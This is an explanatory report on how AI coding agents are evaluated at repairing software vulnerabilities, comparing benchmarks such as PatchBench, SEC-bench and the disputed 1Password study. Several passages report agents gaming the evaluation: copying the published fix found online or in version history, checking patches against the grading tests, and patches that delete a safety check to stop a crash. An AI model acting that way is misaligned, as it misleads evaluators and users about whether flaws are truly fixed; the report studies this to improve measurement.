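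In Le and colleagues' results, the developer's-test rate rose by 16.9 percentage points from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, and the PoC rate rose by 12.5. These figures don't support their conclusion that the developer's-test rate improves much more slowly than the PoC rate. Nearly three quarters of the rise in the developer's-test rate came with Opus 4.7. That rate is still much lower than the PoC rate, however. A benchmark that checked only the PoC would score Opus 4.7 at 90%, although the model failed the developer's test on 44 of the 112 bugs.

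These three models are not among the newest, so current ones may do better. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The bugs come from projects that build reliably and whose developers write tests for their fixes, so the rates may not carry over to less well-maintained projects.

### How the setup changes the score

The same researchers also varied what the agent received, keeping Sonnet 4.0 and the bugs the same. The agent stopped the PoC in 92% of the C/C++ cases when the prompt included the scripts for building and testing each project, and in 72% when it didn't. C and C++ projects each have their own way of building, and an agent that can't compile the program can't try out its patch. Go and Rust have standard commands for this, and the scripts made little difference. The PoC rate went from 72.6% to 69.4% in Go and from 80% to 84% in Rust.

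The C/C++ group is small, so those 20 points amount to five bugs. The share that passed the developer's tests rose from 28% to 36%, or two bugs. So most of the extra patches that stopped the crash still didn't do what the developers wanted.

Showing the agent a readable PoC had a similar effect. In the Go cases, the PoC is a short program that calls the faulty function, so it shows where the problem is and how other code uses the function. With this program in the prompt, the PoC rate rose from 69.4% to 95.2% (16 more bugs) and the developer's-test rate rose from 41.9% to 48.4% (four more). In the C/C++ cases, where the PoC is mostly an unreadable data file, both rates stayed the same.

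Le and colleagues attribute the contrast to the format of the PoC. That is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the language. The C/C++ agents already had a crash report that pointed to the failure, and at 92% they had little room to improve.

In separate trials with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.5, some agents found the published fix on the web, in the project's version history, or in a folder that the researchers had left readable. Their patches closely followed the developers' own, so a pass in these cases is poor evidence of repair skill. Programmers routinely look through a project's history, and the fault was in the test, which left the answer there.

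Other faults caused good patches to be scored as failures. One agent correctly fixed a Go web framework and updated a test file to match. The developer's test changed the same file, so the two versions conflicted and the scoring program recorded a failure. Such conflicts affected up to 32% of cases in one complete run. In other cases, a hidden background request in Claude Code added about two minutes to every command, so agents ran out of time for reasons unrelated to the bug. For their main experiments, the researchers deleted the version history and restored the test files before grading.

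They also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that others have used to evaluate patches. None of the five benchmarks for agents guarded against all nine problems on their list. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, suggests that buyers of AI repair tools ask vendors about the same points, such as whether the agent had internet access and how the vendor counted timeouts.

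### Can a developer's test reject a good fix?

A developer's test checks every patch against one solution. Suppose a program crashes on an empty file, and its developers decide it should return an empty list. A model's patch might return an error instead. If the documentation allows either, a test that requires the empty list will reject a valid fix.

Five security tests rejected valid alternative fixes in CVE-Bench, a patching benchmark that Gatti Pinheiro (2026) presented in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*. (Steel lists an unrelated benchmark with the same name, which measures whether agents can exploit vulnerabilities.) Five models each tried to fix 20 vulnerabilities in Python projects, with three versions of the prompt, for a total of 60 runs per model. Gatti Pinheiro announced the problem with the tests on 28 May 2026. After he corrected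 them, each model's score rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, or roughly two to four runs. The order of the models didn't change, and the best one, GPT-5.5, now scored 50%.

The correction is evidence of a real risk, but it doesn't measure how often developers' own tests go wrong. Gatti Pinheiro wanted to use developers' tests, but many fixes came without any. So he had Claude Sonnet write tests from the advisory, the vulnerable code and the developers' fix, and checked that each test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed version. A test can do both and still reject every solution except the developers'.

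Many of the remaining failures were genuine. In JupyterHub, a server for shared programming notebooks, a security check had an overly broad exemption. GPT-5.4-mini found the right file, but it removed a different exemption and left the vulnerable one in place. Its patch passed all the old tests, and no test available to the model would have caught the mistake.

Developers' fixes are imperfect too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated vulnerability repair, cites a finding that about 12% of security patches are defective: 7% don't fully remove the vulnerability and 5% introduce a new one. If a test is based on a defective fix, patches with the same defect may pass it.

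Developers' tests can also be too lenient. Yu and colleagues read all 1,702 patches that had passed the developer's test and compared them with the developers' fixes:

- 74% were equivalent to the developers' fix.
- 12% worked but were harder to recognise as correct, and 3% were less efficient.
- 10% got around a check instead of fixing the fault, for example by deleting the safety check that had stopped the program.

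The reverse error, a good patch that fails, is harder to estimate from their data. They assigned every rejected patch to a category of fault, and counted a patch as missing the root cause whenever it changed a different function from the developers' patch. This assumes the developers chose the only right place to fix the bug.

Some bad patches pass the developer's test and some good ones can fail it, so the developer's-test rate is strictly neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share of correct patches. Le and colleagues recommend treating it as a lower bound on patch quality, while Yu and colleagues, a team with some of the same members, describe it as an upper bound on the share that are correct. It is still a much better estimate than the PoC rate. Across the main experiments of Le and colleagues, only one of 734 outcomes passed the developer's test without also stopping the PoC.

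### What expert review adds

Some tools look equally good until people read their patches. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) compared their repair agent, Kumushi, with OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, on 178 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, using GPT-5.2 for both. Kumushi first spends up to 12 hours creating variants of the proof-of-concept input that also crash the program. It records which functions run before each crash, adds others that static analysis connects to the failure, and gives the model the 20 that seem most relevant. Codex decides for itself which code to read.

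The researchers measured patch quality in two tiers. In the automatic tier, a patch had to stop the PoC, pass the project's existing tests, and survive 12 hours of fuzzing that started from the PoC. They didn't use developers' tests. Fuzzing rejected 44 of the 349 patches that had passed the first two checks, leaving 153 from Codex and 152 from Kumushi.

In the second tier, eight graduate students with experience in security research assessed the patches that had passed the first. Three of them examined each bug. They reproduced the crash, worked out its cause, and labelled each patch a root-cause fix or a symptom fix without knowing which tool had written it. The majority label became the patch's final label. The students could consult the developers' patch but didn't treat it as the only right answer, so a patch of a different design could still count as a root-cause fix.

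| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the automatic tier | 153 | 152 |
| Root-cause fixes | 119 (77.8%) | 129 (84.9%) |
| Symptom fixes | 34 | 23 |
| Patches with unrelated changes | 33 (21.6%) | 43 (28.3%) |
| Average model cost per bug | $0.86 | $4.02 |

The raters therefore classed 57 of the 305 surviving patches, almost one in five, as symptom fixes. The difference between the tools in root-cause fixes is small enough to be due to chance, but a direct comparison gave a clearer result. On the 144 bugs that both tools had patched, the raters preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and considered the two equal in 37. A split this uneven would be unlikely if the tools were equally good (p = 0.0065).

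A bug in the audio library libsndfile illustrates the raters' distinction. A malformed sound file can specify a block size that doesn't match its number of channels, which makes the decoding loop write past the end of a buffer. Kumushi's patch rejects such a file when the program reads its header. Codex identified the same mismatch, but after reading more code it put limits inside the loop instead. Its patch prevents the bad write but still accepts the malformed file. The raters' label "symptom fix" covers both patches like this one and patches that leave the program open to attack, so it doesn't necessarily mean the program is still vulnerable.

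Codex did better than Kumushi on a bug in mruby, where the compiler produced a damaged instruction that caused a crash much later. Codex wrote its own tool to inspect the compiled code and traced the damage back to the compiler. Kumushi's analysis couldn't trace the fault back that far, and its patch only added a check at the point of the crash.

Kumushi's lead warrants caution for three reasons. Its developers wrote the scoring rules, which put root-cause repair, the tool's main aim, ahead of everything else. Kumushi's prompt contained guidelines for good fixes and Codex's did not, which may explain some of the difference. The raters also disagreed fairly often. Pairs of raters agreed on a patch's root-cause label 81% of the time for Codex and 86% for Kumushi, but on which patch was better only 68% of the time.

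Time is the main obstacle to wider use of expert review. Wang and colleagues put each review at about 16 minutes, or roughly 240 hours to review 305 patches three times. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* also relied on manual review to find patches that pass every automatic check without fixing the flaw, and the effort limited the team to one run per configuration.

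Wang and colleagues suggest that software could do some of this work by flagging patches that change only functions named in the crash report. Such a filter would also flag many good patches, because about 60% of fixes belong in one of those functions, according to an earlier study they cite.

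## How well do models repair known vulnerabilities now?

The best coding agents of 2026 stop a known crash in almost every case, but only about 60% of their patches pass stricter checks. In 2025, models that answered a single prompt repaired less than a quarter of the flaws they were given. Models have improved since then, but in most of the newer tests they also work as agents and can try out their patches.

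### Single prompts in 2025

The main experiment of *VulnRepairEval* tested 12 models on 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects. Each model received the vulnerable source files and had to return either one patch or a statement that the code needed no change. As in the 2023 study, the models couldn't test their patches, but here they also had to find the flaw, and the prompt didn't reveal that the code contained a known vulnerability.

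To check a patch, the test software builds two copies of the project, identical except for the patch, in separate containers and runs a working exploit against both. The exploit must succeed on the original copy, which confirms that the test works, and fail on the patched one. The software runs no regression tests.

Even by this lenient standard, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, repaired only five of the 23 flaws (21.7%). DeepSeek R1 repaired four and GPT-4o none. Most failures came before the model attempted a repair. In a closer analysis of six models, each missed the flaw in 57% to 78% of cases. In one case, DeepSeek R1 correctly identified the vulnerability, a regular expression that could take extremely long on some inputs, but rated the risk minimal and wrote no patch. DeepSeek V3 labeled the code safe in 20 cases, and all three patches it wrote worked.

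GPT-4o scored zero partly because of formatting errors. The models had to write their patches as a "diff", a list of changes with exact line numbers and surrounding code. GPT-4o found nothing to fix in 11 cases, and none of its other answers applied cleanly to the source files. The test software allowed slightly wrong line numbers, but many of the patches were still too badly formed to apply.

The researchers also ran eight of the models in SWE-agent, an open-source agent harness. DeepSeek V3 went from three repairs to six and GPT-4o from none to two, while DeepSeek R1 fell from four to one. The models had only 23 flaws to repair, so most of these changes could be due to chance. DeepSeek V3's patches tended to block the exploit by filtering out dangerous input instead of correcting the faulty logic.

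### How much does an agent add?

In *Vul4Py*, Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger difference. They had Claude Sonnet 4 repair 100 Python vulnerabilities, first from a single prompt and then inside three agent harnesses. In every setup, they told the model which files and lines the developers had changed. Each patch had to pass the developers' test for the fix and the project's existing tests, and two of the researchers then compared it with the developers' version.

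| Claude Sonnet 4 used in | Passed both tests | Judged correct | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single prompt | 5 | 4 | $0.05 | 6 seconds |
| SWE-agent | 24 | 22 | $1.43 | 34 minutes |
| Trae Agent | 30 | 29 | $7.52 | 96 minutes |
| OpenHands | 43 | 41 | $1.32 | 8 minutes |

Bui and colleagues attribute the tenfold gap to the agents' ability to run code and revise their patches. But the agents could also read the whole project and edit files directly instead of writing a diff. They were given commands for validating their work and told to produce a patch that passed both tests, so they could in effect check their patches against the tests used to grade them.

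*PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) helps to separate these advantages by varying the information models received about the same flaws. It tested models on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. A successful patch had to block the exploit and pass functional tests. The standard prompt contained the vulnerable function, a description of the flaw and an earlier fix for a similar one, so it was not strictly zero-shot. The table shows how many flaws Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired.

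| Information supplied | Model alone | In SWE-agent | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 52 | 53 | 49 |
| Without the description and example | 29 | 30 | 48 |
| Standard prompt plus test results, up to five rounds | 122 | 105 | 129 |
| Without the vulnerable function | not tested | 32 | 43 |
| Without the function, but with test results | not tested | 87 | 82 |

With the standard prompt, running the model in an agent harness made almost no difference. Telling the model why its patch had failed more than doubled the number of repairs, even without a harness. Much of the agents' lead in Vul4Py may therefore come from access to the tests.

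A developer who has just received a bug report may have an exploit to test against, but seldom has a finished test for a fix that nobody has written yet. The scores with feedback are therefore realistic for blocking the exploit but optimistic for the rest of the repair.

Wei and colleagues also found that three models repaired an average of 54.3 flaws when the prompt marked the lines that the developers had changed, compared with 46.3 when it contained the function without marked lines. Marking the wrong lines reduced the average to 42.7, so a bug report that gives the wrong location can be worse than one that gives no exact location.

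### From 97% on SEC-bench to 59% on PatchBench

An agent that can run the PoC repeatedly can keep changing the code until the crash disappears, so passing the final PoC check is weak evidence that the flaw is fixed. Meta demonstrated this problem in April 2025 with AutoPatchBench, a set of C and C++ flaws found by fuzzing. In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, models received the crash trace and the source code of the functions in it, and could retry if the build or the PoC check failed. They stopped the crash in about 60% of cases, but only 5% to 11% of the flaws had a patch that also passed ten minutes of further fuzzing and a comparison of the program's internal state with that of the developers' version.

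Even those figures were probably too high. Security experts read 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had passed the fuzzing, and accepted five. The automatic comparison had passed all five, but also seven that the experts rejected.

The models in that trial are now obsolete, but newer agents show the same pattern at a higher level. SEC-bench contains 300 C and C++ tasks. For each task, the agent receives the project, the PoC, the sanitizer's crash report, and commands for building and testing. It passes if the PoC no longer causes an error. Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-bench, and it passed 97.3% of the tasks. On PatchBench, with the same kinds of information and the same $5 limit per task, it solved 59.2%.

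#### How PatchBench builds a task

Shen and colleagues wanted tasks that an agent could not solve by recalling a published fix or by adding a check where the program crashed. They built each one in six steps:

1. They took a historical flaw from ARVO, a collection of reproducible C and C++ vulnerabilities, and identified the functions involved in the developers' fix.
2. They ran the PoC and kept the flaw only if those functions were absent from the crash trace, the list of functions active at the moment of the crash. The route to the faulty code also had to differ enough from the route to the crash.
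3. They reversed the developers' fix and inserted the old flaw into the newest version of the project where it still worked.
4. They rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old patch no longer fits.
5. They wrote a reference patch by hand, based on the developers' fix but without unrelated changes. They discarded a task if the original "fix" had not dealt with the cause. One such commit, in the graphics library Skia, had stopped the crash only by changing how the program interpreted the fuzzer's input.
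6. They kept the task if a fuzzer worked on it and the project had usable unit tests, which check small parts of a program.

In the second step, they measured how much two lists of functions overlap. If *P* is the set of functions active when the program first reaches the code that needs fixing, and *C* is the set active at the crash, the overlap is

ρ = |*P* ∩ *C*| / |*P* ∪ *C*|,

the number of functions in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose *P* contains `main`, `parse` and `read_header`, and *C* contains `main`, `parse` and `draw`. Two of the four functions appear in both, so ρ is 0.5, the highest value that PatchBench allows.

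The result is 213 tasks from 32 projects, covering 16 types of weakness.

#### How PatchBench checks a patch

The checks need many inputs besides the PoC. For each task, the researchers ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each, the first on inputs that follow nearly the same path as the PoC and the second on the program more broadly. Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch also trigger the flaw, and the first fuzzer found a median of 33 of these per task. Inputs that crash neither version serve as examples of normal use.

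For security, a patch must then stop every crash-triggering input from causing a sanitizer error. For behaviour, normal inputs must cause no new errors and produce the same output as with the reference patch. The patched program must also pass every unit test that the reference version passes.

| Agent | Stops the PoC | Stops all crash-triggering inputs | Keeps the intended behaviour | Solved (both conditions) |
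|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |

Ranking agents by the PoC check can even put them in the wrong order. In the last two rows, GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

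#### What accounts for the gap?

Most of the drop in Codex's score on PatchBench comes from the extra checks, which test other inputs and compare the program's behaviour. Codex stopped the original crash about as often on PatchBench (97.2%) as on SEC-bench (97.3%), even though the PatchBench tasks were designed to make old fixes useless.

The choice of tasks probably also affects the scores. Every PatchBench flaw has its cause outside the crash trace, so a quick check added at the crash site is unlikely to be a proper fix. Only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks are of this kind, and on those, 64% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash trace and still passed. A more typical mix of flaws might produce a score above 59%, though still well below 97%.

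Memorised fixes are harder to measure. Shen and colleagues developed a similarity score called DiffBLEU for comparing an agent's patch with the developers':

DiffBLEU = 0.3 *B* + 0.3 *B*<sub>w</sub> + 0.2 *A* + 0.2 *D*

*B* is the overlap in short sequences of code, and *B*<sub>w</sub> is the same measure with more weight on programming keywords. *A* compares the structure of the code around the change, and *D* compares how data flows through it. The researchers treated a score above 0.75 as a sign of memorisation, a threshold they chose using 100 patches that three people had labelled by hand. In another 100 patches, people also judged every patch above the threshold to be substantially similar.

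On SEC-bench, a larger share of patches exceeded the threshold when models worked in an agent harness than when they worked from a code excerpt without one. The share rose from 8.3% to 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, from 10.7% to 27.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and from 13.0% to 24.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash in OpenHands. Shen and colleagues suggest that an agent finds more of the surrounding code, which helps the model recall the fix.

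A model may also match the reference patch without having memorised it, because many flaws have one obvious repair, such as adding a missing bounds check, and an agent that investigates the project properly is more likely to find it. People can confirm that two patches look alike, but not whether memorisation is the reason. On PatchBench, the share of patches above the similarity threshold fell to between 0% and 1.4%. That is consistent with memorisation, but about 40% of the PatchBench patches changed entirely different places from the reference patch, so they would have scored low even if memorisation played no part.

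The 59% figure seems reasonably sound. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and judged all of them wrong. However, they also found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the cause unfixed. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's success rate only to 61.5%. Of the 213 tasks in the main test, there were 67 that none of the 11 agents solved.

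### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe it in a survey. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects with 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws by hand so that no model could have seen the fixes.

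The systems had to find the flaws themselves, so their results aren't directly comparable with scores from tests that supply a PoC. A patch earned three to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two. The organisers ran each patch against the triggering inputs from all the teams, and according to *PatchIsland* (2026), they also checked patches by hand after the contest. A system that was wrong half the time on a project lost only 6% of its points there.

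As on PatchBench, some patches passed every automatic check but were wrong. Shen and colleagues, citing the contest survey, put the share at 16% to 38% of the patches from Claude Code and from the contest winner, Team Atlanta.

The top three systems also took part in PatchBench, where they received the PoC, as every system did, and ran on newer models than in the contest. Team Atlanta's Atlantis solved 48.4% of the tasks, Trail of Bits' Buttercup 42.7% and Theori's RoboDuck 29.6%. All three solved fewer tasks than the general-purpose Codex, although Atlantis had a budget of $20 per task instead of $5.

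Shen and colleagues attribute part of this to designs that compensated for weaker models. For instance, one component of Atlantis can change only one function per patch. Other failures had little to do with repair skill. RoboDuck ended its run when a patch failed to apply, and Buttercup's search tool found no relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks. The rankings are therefore better evidence about these particular programs than about whether specialised repair systems are a good idea.

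### Which flaws and fixes still cause trouble?

The most common mistake on PatchBench was a local check that blocked one route to the crash. It accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the proof of concept (PoC) but failed the later checks. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the program wrote past the list's end, but other inputs could still carry the same bad values to different lists.

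Some patches removed the crash but changed the program's results. In Assimp, which imports 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter, and so wrote past the end of a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which prevented the overflow but changed the number of faces in the finished model. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information about encrypted connections.

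Large fixes are especially difficult. Wei and colleagues grouped the flaws they tested by the size of the developers' patch. Across all 13 models and agents, the average success rate was 32.5% for patches of up to five lines and about 2% for those of more than 50. None of the 13 repaired any of the seven flaws whose fix involved more than two files. These results come from single attempts by 2025 models, so the trend is more informative than the exact rates.

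The type of flaw also affects how well models repair it. *Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) examined 319 patches that Gemini Flash wrote for 64 vulnerabilities in Java programs. The paper gives the model's version as 2.0 in one place and 3.0 in another. The model received the vulnerable code and the CWE type in a single prompt and wrote five patches per flaw. Only 24.8% of the patches compiled, blocked the exploit and passed the functional tests.

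| Type of flaw | Patches | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite loop (CWE-835) | 40 | 45% |
| Unsafe loading of external XML content (CWE-611) | 25 | 40% |
| Access to files outside a permitted folder (CWE-22) | 25 | 20% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 30 | 17% |
| Permissions (CWE-264) | 20 | 15% |
| Input validation (CWE-20) | 40 | 0% |

Al-Maamari suggests that input validation is hard because the model has to know what counts as valid in a particular program. The Libtiff flaw in the 2023 study posed the same difficulty, since the developers chose a limit that no crash report contained. The fault behind an infinite loop, by contrast, is usually visible in the code. The explanation is plausible, but each row of the table covers only four to eight vulnerabilities, with five patches for each, so a few unusually hard ones could account for the zero.

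The study also classed 51.4% of the patches as both insecure and "breaking", but most of these must have failed only a small share of the functional tests, because three quarters of all the patches passed at least 96.8% of the tests. The 33 patches that passed every functional test but left the program vulnerable are more worrying, because a team that relied on those tests alone would have accepted them.

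### Results from newer models

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues at Collinear AI tested more recent models on CWE-bench in November 2026. They created 250 tasks by inserting new flaws into real open-source projects, and the agent had to both find and fix each flaw. To guard against memorisation, they made sure the known fix for each project's earlier vulnerability would not pass.

| Model | Average success per attempt | Solved at least once in four attempts | Cost per attempt |
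|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | $1.85 |
| Muse Wonder | 66.1% | 78.8% | $2.73 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% | 77.2% | $3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | $3.87 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | $0.04 |

Agents did better on CWE-bench than on PatchBench, even though they had a PoC and a crash report on PatchBench. The models tested on CWE-bench are newer, but the two tests are also hard for different reasons. PatchBench selects flaws whose cause is far from the crash, and compares the patched program's output on many inputs with the output of the reference patch. CWE-bench covers a much wider range of flaws and checks behaviour with a prepared set of tests. Programming language doesn't explain the difference, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 75% on CWE-bench's C and C++ tasks.

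The hardest group of flaws in CWE-bench involved trust between systems and the handling of requests, such as a server that accepts a request without checking where it came from. The best agent succeeded in 58.3% of attempts on these flaws and 59.8% on flaws in login and session handling. GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5% on cryptography and stored secrets. Input validation was not one of the two hardest groups, which is another reason to doubt that Al-Maamari's result of zero is a fixed limit of language models.

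The averages also don't show how consistent the agents are. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 132 tasks in all four attempts, 66 in some but not all, and 52 in none. GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks in all four attempts (138), but it solved only 182 at least once, compared with 198 for Opus. Refusals by a model's safety filter counted as failures, so some scores may understate what a model can do.

Different agents often succeeded on different tasks. Between them, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon solved 226 of the 250 tasks at least once, and all 11 agents in the test together left only 20 unsolved. A team could therefore fix more flaws by using several agents than by using any one of them, if it could identify the good patches.

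## Why was a 2026 study of 6,480 AI patches disputed?

In August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password published *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (the acronym refers to patches that look like fixes but contain defects), a study in which two leading models cleanly fixed a vulnerability in only 26% of attempts. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet chose six vulnerabilities with complicated fixes and gave the models wrong advice in some runs, conditions that news summaries often left out. Critics attacked the study's prompts, grading and scholarship, and its lack of a comparison with human programmers. 1Password issued a revised version on 26 October. The figures are useful evidence about difficult repairs, but they don't give a general failure rate for AI patches.

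### How the study worked

Hoodlet explained in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet*, an interview with Bressers (2026), that the researchers chose recent vulnerabilities to avoid contamination.

Developers disclosed the six chosen flaws between 26 March and 12 May 2026. All six were serious flaws in open-source software, averaging 9.1 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. Developers had already fixed each one by changing several files, functions or code paths. One flaw let a user gain extra privileges in an operating-system kernel, and one was a use-after-free in a web browser. The other four let an attacker run code in a message broker, a mail server, a framework for AI applications and a command-line coding assistant.

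ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each worked in three environments: one-shot patching, repeated attempts with a validator, and free exploration. The nine prompts for each flaw varied in writing style and in the quality of the information they gave. Each model made 20 attempts at every combination of environment and prompt for each of six flaws, which produced 6,480 patches in total. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked for the developers' fix.

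The two models also graded the patches. Each patch went to the other model and to a fresh copy of the one that wrote it. Both graded it against the developers' fix, and the researchers averaged the two verdicts. The results below come from 1Password's revised summary, *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026).

| Outcome | Share of 6,080 patches |
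|---|---|
| Fixed the vulnerability and kept the program's behaviour | 26.0% |
| Fixed the vulnerability but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

Some patches in the second group rejected valid input along with malicious input or changed how the program reads expressions. In the third group, incomplete fixes were far more common than new flaws. According to Yamashita (山下, 2026), in *AI生成の“修正パッチ”、4回に3回は「欠陥あり」*, a Japanese article on the revised paper, 51.5% of all patches left the original flaw open and 4.5% added a new one, so about 2% did both.

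More than a third of the patches that fixed the vulnerability were fragile. In the AI framework, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions and can run code. Both models often neutralised certain characters in the input, which blocked the known attack but left the dangerous component in place. A sound fix replaces that component with a restricted version.

Even when the prompt contained carefully checked, correct guidance, the share of clean fixes was only 31%. It was 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. Yamashita notes that some models followed a wrong instruction even after their own tools had returned evidence against it.

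Each attempt cost an average of $2.11 with ChatGPT 5.5 and $2.81 with Claude Opus 4.8. At a 26% success rate, a clean fix costs a little over $9 on average, but someone still has to work out which of roughly four patches is clean. *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI* (Wheeler, 2026), an OpenSSF guide, quotes the researchers' argument that judging such a patch takes at least as much understanding as writing a good one by hand.

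### Who had a stake in the result?

1Password sells security products and used the paper to launch a research unit. The unit's web page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, presents the failure figures as results for "AI-generated patches" in general, above links to product demonstrations.

Trail of Bits, the security firm that published the most detailed criticism, is a partner of OpenAI, which makes one of the two models. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes their joint programme for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software. The 1Password paper includes a case study of two patches from that programme, so Trail of Bits was also defending its own work. According to Hussain's *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (2026), the paper's three researchers all came to 1Password from Trail of Bits. Hussain, another critic, is also a former Trail of Bits employee.

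Davi Ottenheimer made the harshest attack in flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026). He accuses 1Password of deliberate deception, announces a legal complaint, and devotes part of the post to an unrelated political quarrel with one of its executives.

Readers can check the main counts themselves, because 1Password released all 6,480 patches and the software that produced and graded them.

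### Did wrong instructions drag down the average?

Trail of Bits disputed the study in September 2026 in *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. Two of the prompts told the agents to apply a wrong fix, and in some experiments the agents could not compile or test their patches. Trail of Bits argued that the 26% average is therefore a poor guide to ordinary work and could discourage teams from fixing flaws that a model can repair.

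The published figures allow a rough check of the first point. Suppose each of the nine prompts contributed equally and the two misleading ones produced 15% clean fixes. The other seven then averaged

(9 × 26 − 2 × 15) / 7 ≈ 29%.

Even if the misleading prompts had produced no clean fixes, the other prompts would have averaged a clean-fix rate of only 33%, so the wrong instructions lowered the overall rate by at most about seven percentage points.

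The ban on testing could matter more, since Wei and colleagues found that test feedback more than doubled the number of repairs in their benchmark. If the ban covered one of the three environments, and neither that environment nor the two misleading prompts produced any clean fixes, the remaining attempts would have averaged a 50% clean-fix rate. The real figure is probably well below this upper limit.

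1Password replied that the first phase was meant to model plausible constraints on developers, including mistaken information. That is reasonable, since bug reports are sometimes wrong. But nobody knows how often, and the researchers chose the share of misleading prompts. The 26% average over all nine prompts depends on that choice, so the separate results for correct and incorrect guidance are more informative.

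The critics also disagree about those separate results. Ottenheimer says the August paper reported a success rate of 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance, while 1Password gives 31% and 15%. The two figures for correct guidance must cover different prompts, flaws or outcomes.

### Would a higher reasoning setting have helped?

Both models have a setting that controls how much effort they spend on a problem. The researchers left it at the default, which was medium for ChatGPT 5.5 and high for Claude Opus 4.8. Trail of Bits objected that neither model ran at its highest setting, and 1Password conceded in the revised post that its constraints may have limited what the tools could produce.

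It is unclear how much the effort setting lowered the models' results. On PatchBench, raising the spending limit fivefold increased Codex's success rate by only about two percentage points. But a spending limit isn't the same as an effort setting, and an agent that doesn't use up its budget gains nothing from a larger one. 1Password appears to have measured the models as many developers would first use them, not at their best.

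### What does it mean that 86% of patches blocked the exploit?

After excluding attempts that appeared to use the developers' fix, Trail of Bits found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches, or 86%, blocked the exploit supplied with the task. Blocking one exploit is a much weaker test than a clean fix, so this result does not refute the 26% figure. Wheeler points out that Trail of Bits itself warned that 86% is far too high as a measure of repair.

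The 3,067 patches are also only about half of the 6,080 that 1Password graded, so part of the difference may come from which attempts each side counted. The rest of the difference follows a pattern that other tests have found. In PatchBench, for example, the best agent stopped nearly every known crash but solved only 59% of the tasks.

The patches support this explanation. The models often blocked the path that the supplied exploit used but missed a parallel path to the same flaw. Ottenheimer, otherwise a severe critic of the study, accepts this finding because it comes from reading the patches and doesn't depend on the automatic grades.

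Anthropic similarly advised 1Password to check patches by running them instead of only inspecting the code, and to keep experts as the final reviewers for now. Trail of Bits released two tools with its criticism, one to help agents test their fixes and one to help engineers review them. The two sides therefore disagree much more about how to describe the failure rate of AI patches than about how to use them.

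### Were the graders reliable?

Ottenheimer objected that the models under test had graded their own work and each other's. Any blind spot the models share could affect both the patches and the grades. In the paper's check, the automatic grade matched the researchers' review in 65.9% of cases.

Ottenheimer's conclusion that the graders were "wrong one time in three" goes too far, because people also disagree about patches, and with five possible grades some disagreements may be minor. If one reader called a patch clean and another said it slightly changed behaviour, that would count as a mismatch. Still, 65.9% agreement is low for a grading system that produced every main result.

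The known errors make the models look better than they were. The developers' first fix for the kernel flaw contained an off-by-one error, meaning a limit was wrong by one position. They corrected it in their next change, but the graders' answer key contained only the faulty version. The researchers compared the code directly with the corrected fix and found the same error in 129 of 400 ChatGPT patches and 119 of 383 Claude patches. The graders had caught only 24 of these 248.

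If each of the 224 missed errors counts as a new vulnerability, the share of patches that added one rises from 4.5% to about 8%. In the worst case, where the graders had scored all 224 as clean fixes, the true clean rate would be about 22% instead of 26%.

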